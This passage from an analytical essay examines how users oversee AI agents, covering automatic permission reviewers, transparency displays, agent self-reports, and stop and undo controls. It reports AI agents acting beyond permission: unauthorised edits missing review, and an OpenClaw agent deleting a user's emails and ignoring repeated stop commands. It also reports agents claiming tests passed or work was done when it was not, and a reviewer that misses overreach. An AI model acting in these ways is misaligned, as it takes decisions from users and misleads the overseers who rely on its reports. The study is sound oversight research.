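Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that never reached the reviewing model. When the agent couldn't find the normal command for a job, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. Auto mode treats such edits as routine programming, so all 51 unauthorised edits ran without review. The agent used the tool that was available and wasn't trying to evade the check.

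However, the model also missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it did review (70.3%), so the exemption for file edits explains only about 11 points of the 64-point gap between the two studies. One type of task, clearing out stored files, accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, but the miss rate for the other three types combined was still 64%.

Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected actions that a person had noticed and objected to, which tend to be conspicuous. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so that a wrong action looked almost the same as a right one. For example, a command to cancel job 4819 instead of job 4812 looks ordinary, and a reviewer that can't see who owns the jobs has little evidence that the command is wrong. Ji and colleagues say that the two rates aren't comparable, though they describe Anthropic's figures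 as coming from production traffic when the overeager cases were a small selected set.

In Anthropic's comparison with human testers, the reviewer caught 89% of clearly dangerous commands. It caught 83% of the overeager actions from real sessions and 19% of the unauthorised actions in AmPermBench. The tests used different versions and methods, but the results suggest that automatic review is much better at recognising danger than at working out what the user has allowed.

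AmPermBench covers only one model and four artificial types of task, and the reviewer may have changed since April 2026. A language model judged the individual actions and agreed with a human checker on 44 of 50. The 81% miss rate comes from requests designed to be hard, so readers should not expect the same rate in ordinary programming.

Both problems have partial remedies. If software can reverse an action, the system can run the command first and then decide whether to keep the result. *Shall We Approve?*, an October 2026 study, uses a test system that rolls back a command if the reviewer blocks it, so a review could consider what the command did. If permissions are unclear, the user can state the limits beforehand. Qu and colleagues found that coding agents overreach less when the prompt spells out those limits.

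The reviewer could also pass doubtful actions to the user. In AmPermBench, the reviewer became stricter when the targets were more important, but its wrongful refusals rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, and it still missed 74.7% of the unauthorised actions. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm authorised high-risk actions instead of refusing them.

Yan's experiment shows the difficulty with relying on that. The model passed all seven overreaching actions to the user for approval, and people approved 46% of them. If it had refused everything it was unsure about, it would have stopped all seven, but it would also have blocked three of the 11 actions the user needed, including the ride to the airport.

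## Transparency: what the user has to be able to see

When a standing rule or an automatic reviewer lets an agent act without asking, the user depends on what the product shows them. Matt Robb could have canceled the keyboard pickup if he had known about it in time. Transparency is the user's ability to see what a system is doing, why, and what effect it has. A proactive system acts on guesses, so its user also needs to see what it has assumed.

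### Four things a system can show

In an earlier example, the user heard a strike warning and decided to take the train to Lisbon, but the assistant still assumed they meant to fly.

| What the user sees | On the cancelled flight | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| What the system has sensed or assumed | The airline has cancelled the 18:10; assumed that you still want to fly | The wrong assumption itself |
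| What it intends to do | Book the 20:45 | That a mistake is coming, but not its cause |
| Why | You have a meeting in Lisbon at 09:00, and the 20:45 arrives tonight | The evidence behind the choice, which doesn't include the train |
| What the effect will be | €210 charged to your card, non-refundable | What the mistake would cost |

Most people could not tell any of this from a raw booking command with an offer number and a card number. The command would also be identical if the user did want to fly.

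If the system plainly states what it intends to do, an attentive user can stop the purchase, because they know about the train. But a simple "No" leaves the system's assumption in place. If the user corrects that assumption, the system can fix every later step that depends on it, including the message telling Lisbon about a late arrival.

Seeing the assumptions matters most when the action looks sensible. Suppose the user does want to fly, but a colleague has told them by phone that the meeting has moved to 15:00. A busy user may well approve the 20:45 flight out of habit. The note "Assumed that you must arrive before 09:00" would remind them that a cheaper flight the next morning would do.

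No product can show every assumption its assistant makes, down to the user's passport being valid and Lisbon airport being open. The useful ones to show are those that would change the action if false and that the user can easily check. But the assistant can't list assumptions it hasn't identified, and those may cause the most trouble.

### Intelligibility and accountability

Bellotti and Edwards argued in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001) that context-aware systems should show users what the systems infer. Sensors cannot detect some of what matters about people, such as whether a manager trusts her assistant. The user therefore has to judge what the system should do, and needs the right information to do so. Bellotti and Edwards call a system intelligible if it can show its users what it knows, how it knows it, and what it is doing about it.

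An ordinary thermostat meets this standard fairly well because it displays the temperature it is set to maintain. If the room is very hot and the setting looks reasonable, the user can work out that the air conditioning is faulty. If the setting were hidden, the thermostat would work just as well, but the user couldn't tell a fault from a wrong setting.

Bellotti and Edwards use "accountability" to mean that people should be answerable to each other when a system acts between them. The system therefore has to show who is acting and what they are doing. Bellotti and Edwards describe a system at Apple that played a sound whenever somebody opened a shared folder on a user's computer. The users had shared the folders voluntarily, but some were disturbed to learn how often strangers looked inside.

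Agents that write in their user's name raise the same issue for the people who receive the messages. When Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, the buyer needed to know whether the message came from a person at the address or an agent in a data centre.

Bellotti and Edwards set out four design principles. A system should tell users what it can do and how it currently understands the situation, provide feedback before and after an action, disclose who is acting, and give users control. Because control is a separate principle, their framework doesn't treat information as a substitute for it.

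### Do explanations help?

In 2009, Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami ran a controlled experiment in which more than 200 participants saw examples of how a context-aware system behaved, with different kinds of automatically generated explanation, and were then tested on how well they understood it. Explanations of why the system had done something led to better understanding and more trust. Explanations of why it had *not* done something else led to poorer understanding, although participants still performed adequately.

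For the cancelled flight, a "why" explanation would include the cancellation and the morning meeting. A "why not" explanation might be that the assistant didn't consider the train because it found no train ticket in the user's mail. The second would be more useful to this user, even if "why" explanations teach people more about a system. People who understand a system may still miss its mistakes, and trusting it more helps only if it is trustworthy.

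*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of whether people catch mistakes when using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The agent shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

In one task of the first study, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of the six participants noticed. Participants had plenty of information to look at, but many found it repetitive and too long.

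The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to evidence, and a list of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the list. The list also took the longest to review, at almost nine minutes per task on average, compared with about six and a half for the others.

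These percentages are only suggestive, because each display came with different tasks and the researchers had prepared the displays by hand. The participants' comments help explain the percentages, since people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A process can seem reasonable even when it rests on a wrong guess about what the user wants. For example, reading the airline's email, comparing the later flights and booking the best one is reasonable if the user wants to fly.

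In the final study, the researchers built an interface that spelled out requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). The study had only twelve participants, too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. But a display that raises users' confidence without improving their accuracy increases their sense of control more than their actual control.

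### What users report, and what they may miss

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines what users complain about, whereas laboratory tasks show whether people catch mistakes they have been told to look for. It uses 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents, mostly for programming.

The researchers looked for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect, even if the result was good. They left out general complaints, service outages and tasks that were too hard for the agent. They drew up an initial list of categories from 120 posts, then used a language model to search for missing ones, which added six. The final list has 23 categories in seven groups.

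A language model then sorted all the posts. It found 4,367 that described at least one failure, with 6,623 separate instances between them.

| Group | Share of instances | An example from the group |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | The agent runs on without making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | It ignores an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports an action it never took |
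| Limits of its autonomy | 15.7% | It does work outside the task |
| Social norms | 6.8% | It sounds more certain than it should |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals private data |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | It passes a check without doing the job |

The group on autonomy includes 498 instances of agents expanding the scope of a task and 276 of agents taking a consequential step without asking permission when they should have. Only 81 instances involved agents asking needlessly. The 679 instances in which an agent gave a false account of what it did matter most for transparency. One user learned that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after saying it had changed it.

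The counts don't establish that asking too little is more than three times as common among agents as asking too much, because nobody knows how many tasks the users had delegated or how many needless questions they had answered. People also choose what to post, and a deleted folder is more interesting to write about than an unnecessary question. Failures that nobody noticed don't appear. In a check against human judgments, the model that sorted the posts was correct on 95% of the failures it labelled but found only 66% of those present. For the same reasons, the share of posts that describe a failure, 2.7%, doesn't measure how often agents fail.

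Mittal and colleagues tested this by surveying 73 experienced users of agents. How often a category appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many respondents had experienced it (0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1). Respondents' memories were also unreliable. Only 36 described a specific failure when asked for an example. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it.

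Each participant read short scenarios about five of the 23 categories and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it was to notice. More serious failures tended to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing across the categories. Participants rated bypassing security controls, acting without needed permission and misreporting what had been done as both serious and hard to notice. They rated asking the user when there was no need among the least serious failures, at 1.93 out of 5.

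This is worrying for any design that expects users to spot overreach, but the ratings are partly guesses. Only 187 of the 365 ratings came from people who had experienced the failure. The others imagined it, and they generally rated failures as more serious and harder to notice. Categories that few people had experienced would therefore tend to look worse on both scales. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category, and most worked in software or research. The survey is good evidence of what experienced users fear they would miss, but weaker evidence of what they actually miss.

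### When seeing does not give control

Transparency alone does not give users effective control, because knowledge is only one of the conditions for it and what the user sees may be wrong. Some designers nonetheless treat transparency as a form of control, reasoning that a user who can see everything can intervene.

Information often comes too late for users to act on it. Bellotti and Edwards describe an office system that recorded people's activities and often misinterpreted them, without giving any feedback at the time. One of the two took part in its evaluation and was surprised to learn that it had tracked her before she volunteered. Telling her then was better than never telling her, but she had already lost the chance to refuse. Live displays such as Codellaborator's cursor avoid this delay only while somebody is watching, and people delegate tasks largely so that they don't have to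 watch.

Even a user who sees a mistake immediately may not be able to do much about it. Bellotti and Edwards use AutoCorrect in Microsoft Word as an example. Users see the unwanted change as they type, but they are infuriated by how hard it is to prevent or correct.

They propose matching the form of control to how unsure the system is about what the user wants. If it is slightly unsure, it can act, as long as the user can easily correct it. If it is significantly unsure, it should ask the user to confirm the action first, and if it has no real basis for a guess, it should offer choices. This resembles Horvitz's thresholds but doesn't consider how much harm a mistake would do.

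The account the user reads may also differ from what the agent did. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant was ordering food, and the agent's log was detailed, prompt and easy to find. The participant believed the log when it listed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two.

Agents usually write the reports on their own work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with logs of what programming agents did in 5,851 real sessions. The software around an agent logs each tool call as it happens, so the agent doesn't write the logs itself. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report contained four claims. On average, the reports referred to about one action in eleven.

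A report has to be short, and a user who wants to see all 59 actions can open the log. Leaving some out is harmless if the report includes the ones the user would object to, but the user can't tell from the report whether it does.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the reports with the plans the agents had stated beforehand. When an agent kept to its plan, its report followed what it had done. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan (a correlation of 0.55). The comparison is coarse, since it sorts every step into one of six types, such as reading or writing a file, and it doesn't show that the agents meant to mislead anyone. But the reports described the agents' steps least accurately in the sessions where the agents had departed from their plans, which is when a user most needs an accurate report.

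Some claims had no support in the log. In one report, the agent wrote "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, it said it had uploaded its changes when it had only checked their status. In the cancelled flight example, the assistant would make the same error if it reported that the people in Lisbon know about the late arrival when it had only drafted the email.

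### What a late record is still good for

Defenders of transparency can reply that this sets too high a standard. A user who learns of an action too late to prevent it may still be able to correct it, complain about it, or stop it from happening again.

One participant in Mittal and colleagues' survey described an agent that had gone beyond its task. The participant looked at a full comparison of the files before and after, discarded all the changes and redid the work by hand. This repair would hardly have been possible without the comparison. Since then, the participant has always personally reviewed the changes "rather than trusting the agent's summary".

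Records also help people hold a company to account. Michael and Roesner had the browser's log to support their report to Anthropic about Claude's email drafts, whereas Robb had only screenshots of what Muse had written.

Many users also respond to a failure by changing their instructions to the agent, as Robb did with the new instruction about pickups. This was the longer-term change that people in the survey described most often after a failure (36% of the changes). After failures involving autonomy, they tended to restrict the agent's permissions, and after misrepresentation they tended to check its work by hand.

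For all these purposes, the record has to come from something other than the agent's own summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that an interface could flag any claimed result that no action in the log checked. For example, "All tests pass" would appear with a warning if no test had run. Mittal and colleagues suggest showing screenshots or short replays. Anyone who looked at these would have seen that the item was missing from the cart. An assistant that reports a booking could attach the airline's confirmation, with the fare conditions.

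Somebody still has to read the record, and the Magentic-UI participants often didn't look at every screenshot they had. If the assistant sends a client a message that ends the working relationship, the record can show what happened, but a better rule may come too late because there may be no more messages to that client.

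## User-initiated action: starting, stopping and undoing

Users who spot an agent's mistake still need a way to stop the agent or, if they spot it too late, to reverse what it did. Both are user-initiated actions, meaning that something begins, changes or stops because the user says so.

### Starting, triggering, interrupting and reversing

The simplest way for a user to start the system is to ask it for help, for example by typing "Find me another flight to Lisbon tonight." The user can also set a trigger, such as "If an airline cancels my flight, list the later ones", and the system will start when that happens. The user can interrupt the system while it is working and reverse the result afterwards, for example by cancelling the new ticket.

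Users set a trigger to decide when the system starts, and a standing rule to define what it may do. Even a simple trigger can go off at a moment the user didn't choose. The developer Willison (2026) quotes a notice that scheduled tasks in Claude Cowork run only while the computer is awake and the app is open. If the computer is asleep at the set time, Cowork runs the task once the computer wakes up. A briefing scheduled for 08:00 could arrive after the 09:00 meeting it was meant for.

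Users can also initiate changes to a system's general behavior. A system is adaptable if its users can change how it behaves, as when LookOut's users set their own thresholds for asking and acting. An adaptive system changes itself in response to what it observes, as the Nest does when it rewrites its heating schedule. Many products are both. Nest owners could switch off the "away" function, for example, although the Nest kept adjusting the schedule.

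Adaptable systems are easier to predict, but the user has to know that a setting exists and remember to change it when their life changes. Adaptive systems save the user that work, but the user may have to figure out what has changed and why, as the family with the visiting daughter did.

### Shneiderman against Maes

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents excerpts from the two researchers' debates at two conferences that year about how far software should take the initiative. Ben Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982. In a direct manipulation interface, people point at visible objects, act in small, reversible steps, and see each result within about a tenth of a second. Dragging a file into a folder is an example.

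Shneiderman thought designers made too little use of human eyesight. He showed a chart of how long an agency had taken to decide on treatment for each of 4,700 young offenders. The rules allowed 25 days, and the chart made it obvious that many decisions had taken longer. It also contained odd lines that looked like a software fault. Clicking on them revealed groups of young people from one county, brought in on the same day for drug possession and put on treatment plans together. He doubted anybody could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in such a display.

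His other main premise was that people who can understand and predict a system are willing to take responsibility for what they do with it. Talk of intelligent, autonomous agents undermines this by making the computer look responsible for failures that, in his view, either programmers or operators cause.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, replied that direct manipulation came from a time when nothing on a computer changed unless its owner changed it. The web changed constantly and had no overall structure, many of its new users had no training, and people had more and more to keep track of. Beyond a certain workload, she argued, people have to delegate, and a better interface doesn't remove that need. She said she wouldn't repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, and she didn't mind losing control of the details if the job was done reasonably well.

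Users could delegate a task and still make some of the decisions. In Kasbah, a marketplace built at her laboratory, a student selling a CD could tell an agent to ask for $12, accept no less than $9, finish within two months and hold out for a good price until near the end. Sellers set these limits before the sale, whereas Matt Robb wrote his rule about keyboard pickups after a stranger had come to his door.

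The two agreed on more than the title of the debate suggests. Maes described agents as a complement to direct manipulation and said users must be able to bypass them. She wanted users to understand their agents and never feel out of control, and Shneiderman remarked that he could have written her slide on this. He conceded "half a point" on adaptive software, accepting it "below the table", where it doesn't affect what the user expects to happen. For example, a computer constantly rearranges the space on its disk, but a saved file stays where its owner put it.

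That is a fairly good test for current assistants. An assistant can reorder its own search for flights without involving the user, but it shouldn't buy a ticket that way, because the purchase changes when the user has to be at the airport.

Maes attributed much of her remaining disagreement with Shneiderman to their different examples. Shneiderman's users were professionals with well-organised data, and hers were untrained people on the web. She had deliberately chosen tasks where mistakes would do little harm, such as recommending a web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing. Her case for delegation has grown stronger since 1997, but her tolerance of errors is harder to apply to agents that spend money and write to employers.

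Neither side presented an experiment comparing people who worked with and without an agent. Shneiderman ended by pleading for such studies.

### Problems the user hasn't noticed

The most serious problem with user initiation is that people can't ask for help with something they don't know about. At 14:05 the traveller is in a meeting and believes the 18:10 flight is leaving on time. Even a perfect "Rebook my flight" button is useless to them until they learn of the cancellation, and by then the seats on other flights may be gone. Maes made a similar point in favour of Firefly, an agent that told people about new films they "forgot to ask about".

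The people who looked at Shneiderman's chart noticed late decisions and drug arrests that they hadn't set out to find, so a good display can reveal problems without an agent. But somebody has to look at the display, and a traveller has no particular reason to check the status of every flight during a meeting.

Triggers help with problems the user can anticipate. Almost anyone could think to ask for a message when an airline cancels their flight, but few would think to ask for a warning that the new flight lands after the last train into town.

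A notification splits the initiative between the system, which detects the problem, and the user, who decides what to do about it. This keeps much of what Shneiderman wanted, but it doesn't help when the user can't be reached and the chance to act will soon be gone. The case for letting a system act without asking is strongest in those situations.

The same difficulty applies to stopping and undoing, since a user has to notice an action before objecting to it. Robb couldn't stop a sale he didn't know about. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, noticed what her agent was doing but couldn't stop it from where she was.

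### The inbox that kept emptying

In February 2026 Yue used a chat on her phone to ask OpenClaw, which was running on a Mac mini, to look through her email. By her own account, which Willison reproduces, she told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." Emily's request in the paper on AuthorizationBench was almost the same.

Yue's screenshot shows the agent running a series of commands to clear the inbox, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. She then ran to the Mac mini and, as she later told the agent, killed all the processes on it. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*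 quotes the agent's later message that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without approval.

Yue blamed a process called compaction. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the software compresses the earlier text. Her instruction to wait had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction was lost in the process.

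The agent gave a different account. When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question had just repeated the instruction, so the answer is poor evidence that the agent still had it while clearing the inbox. Yue's explanation is more plausible, though it is her own diagnosis, not an independent finding.

The lost instruction explains why the agent started, but not why Yue's messages failed to stop it. According to its release notes, a test version of OpenClaw numbered 24 February, the day after her posts, added "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" to a list of phrases that abort a run. This suggests that the software had previously passed those messages to the model as ordinary conversation.

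### What a stop has to do

Users must be able to stop an assistant from whatever device they have at hand, including any phone, laptop or car they use to give it tasks. Yue could reach the agent from her phone, but the only stop that worked for her was on a computer somewhere else.

A stop command must also take effect at once. Three minutes passed between Yue's first message and her last, and an agent that handles email in bulk can do a lot in that time. A person working by hand would have been far slower, and anyone watching could have stopped them after a few emails.

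Above all, the software around the model has to enforce the stop. If "stop" is only a message for the model to interpret, the model can fail to follow it for the same reasons it failed to follow the earlier instruction. The surrounding software can block all further commands, whatever text the model produces.

According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, the software now aborts the current run when a message consists only of a listed phrase, such as "stop" or "please stop". By default, any other message steers the run, taking effect the next time the software calls the model. "Please stop deleting my email" isn't on the list, so it would presumably go to the model instead of aborting the run. A frightened user shouldn't have to remember which wording works, and a large red button would be safer. Users can choose a setting in which a new message aborts the current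 run and starts a fresh one, but they would have to find it before they needed it.

The same distinction applies to the original instruction. "Don't action until I tell you to" was a sentence in a conversation, so compaction could remove it, whereas a confirmation requirement built into the mail tool would have remained. In its apology, the agent said it had written a new rule into its memory file. That rule may well outlast one in a chat, but the model still has to read and follow it.

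Stopping one process may not stop everything the agent has started. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that this is a basic difficulty with agentic AI. For example, a personal assistant could stop searching for flights while a scheduled task keeps sending messages about the trip. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a user who wants to end a background process that the agent has launched has to ask the agent to kill it, so stopping the process depends on the model.

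An immediate halt can also leave a job half done. If the user presses stop after the assistant has accepted the airline's refund for the 18:10 but before it has bought the 20:45, the user has no ticket. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state, but Perez points out that such rules rarely specify what counts as a safe state. In the flight example, a sensible assistant would freeze everything first, then tell the user that the refund has gone through but the new ticket hasn't, and let the user decide what to do next.

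Perez also used two language models to code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. He kept 1,213 of them and found no stop in roughly 80%. In incidents involving agentic systems where a stop was possible but absent, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system rather than the legal authority. The 80% can't show how often people manage to stop AI systems in general, because a quick stop may prevent the harm that would have led to a report.

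Even a well-designed stop button depends on somebody pressing it. Perez recounts the death of a man whose clothing caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked button beside the escalator. They could see the danger, and they didn't need permission or special knowledge to press the button. An agent's user often can't see the danger, so designers have even less reason to assume that the user will press a stop button.

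### What undo can restore

Stopping prevents further actions but leaves the earlier ones in place. Whether the user can reverse those depends on what each one did.

| Action | What the user can recover | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Moving an email to the trash | The email, until something empties the trash | A reply the user didn't send because the email was missing |
| Overwriting a file | The old version, if the software kept a copy | Decisions people made using the wrong version |
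| Buying a refundable ticket | The money | A cheaper seat that sold out in the meantime |
| Sending a message | Nothing, though a correction can follow | The recipient has read it |

The last row is the difficult case. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* warns that an agent with permission to send email could send made-up information before its user catches it. The user can send a correction, but the recipient may already have acted on the first email.

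Undoing also gets harder as an agent does more. A person who has trashed one email by accident knows which one to restore. After a run like Yue's, the user has to separate hundreds of messages the agent moved from those they had trashed or archived themselves, unless the product can reverse the whole run at once, which requires a reliable record of what the agent did. Reversing a chain of actions can also fail halfway, for example if the airline takes back the new ticket but the hotel has already given the room to someone else.

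A good undo makes an agent's overreach much less harmful, but it doesn't mean the user authorized the action. Even if Emily had got every email back, her agent would still have made a decision that was hers to make.

### Making an act reversible by delaying it

Permanently deleting an email is irreversible, so the trash delays it. The mail service removes the message from view at once but keeps it for a while, perhaps 30 days, during which the user can change their mind. Mail programs that offer to "undo" sending also rely on a delay. They hold the message for a few seconds, and the user can cancel it during that time but can't recall it once it has been sent.

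A delay protects users more when they are likely to notice the mistake before it ends. Ten seconds helps someone who presses "send" and then sees the wrong name at the top, but not someone who is in a meeting when their assistant writes to a client. To protect the second user, the assistant would have to hold the message until the meeting was over, as with a veto window.

Holding every message would bring back approval fatigue, because the user would face a long queue at the end of the afternoon. It makes more sense to hold only messages that would be awkward to correct, and to send texts like "running ten minutes late" right away.

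The agent also must not be able to shorten the delay. An agent that can empty the trash can make a deletion permanent, and one that can switch off the sending delay can send a message before the user has a chance to cancel it. A simple precaution is to let the agent move email to the trash but allow only the user to empty it.

### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

If stop and undo controls work well, users could let an agent run and step in only when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that many experienced users of Claude Code have started to work more like this. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

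Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic defined a turn as the period from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. These stops mean that users don't have to notice every problem themselves. But they depend on the model recognising that it is unsure, so they don't protect against an agent that is confidently wrong. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

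### Skill or complacency

Anthropic interprets the two rising figures as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when it needs redirecting. On this interpretation, they have learned where their attention is useful. Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, but should look at whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

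The same figures are also consistent with growing complacency. When approval is automatic, interrupting is the user's main remaining check during a run, and experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Some of those turns needed no correction, but users may not have been watching during others. Yue's case shows how a specialist can become complacent. According to Hindustan Times, when asked whether she had been testing the agent, she called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident after weeks of success with the test inbox.

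Interruptions can rise without users checking more overall. A user who approves actions one by one can refuse a bad one at the prompt, and Anthropic's interruption rate doesn't appear to include such refusals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new users refuse something in 10% of turns and interrupt another 5%, while experienced users refuse something in 2% and interrupt another 9%. The experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often, but they step in on only 11% of turns, compared with 15% for new users.

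The number of interruptions also doesn't show whether users are watchful or impatient, since either can lead them to interrupt. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help.

Anthropic acknowledges several other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings push new users towards approving each action, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they dislike. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These users may have been unusually confident from the start, so the curve doesn't by itself show that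 the same person changes with practice.

Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The employees may have learned to intervene only where it helped, or the agent may have improved enough to need them less. Anthropic's internal figures don't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't measure what the employees missed.

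To tell skill from complacency, researchers would need to count the harmful or unauthorised actions that users at each level of experience had a chance to stop, and how many they stopped. Anthropic's later experiment came closer to this. It found that hired testers who had already answered many prompts refused fewer dangerous commands. But these testers were approving actions one by one, not watching an agent run freely.

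Watching a system and interrupting it is safest when most of its mistakes are reversible. Anthropic sampled about a million actions from other companies' and developers' use of Claude and found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, some of which may have been simulations. Nearly half the sample was software engineering, where people can often test an agent's work before releasing it. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action was sending an email to a customer, which a personal assistant with access to a mailbox might do several times a day.
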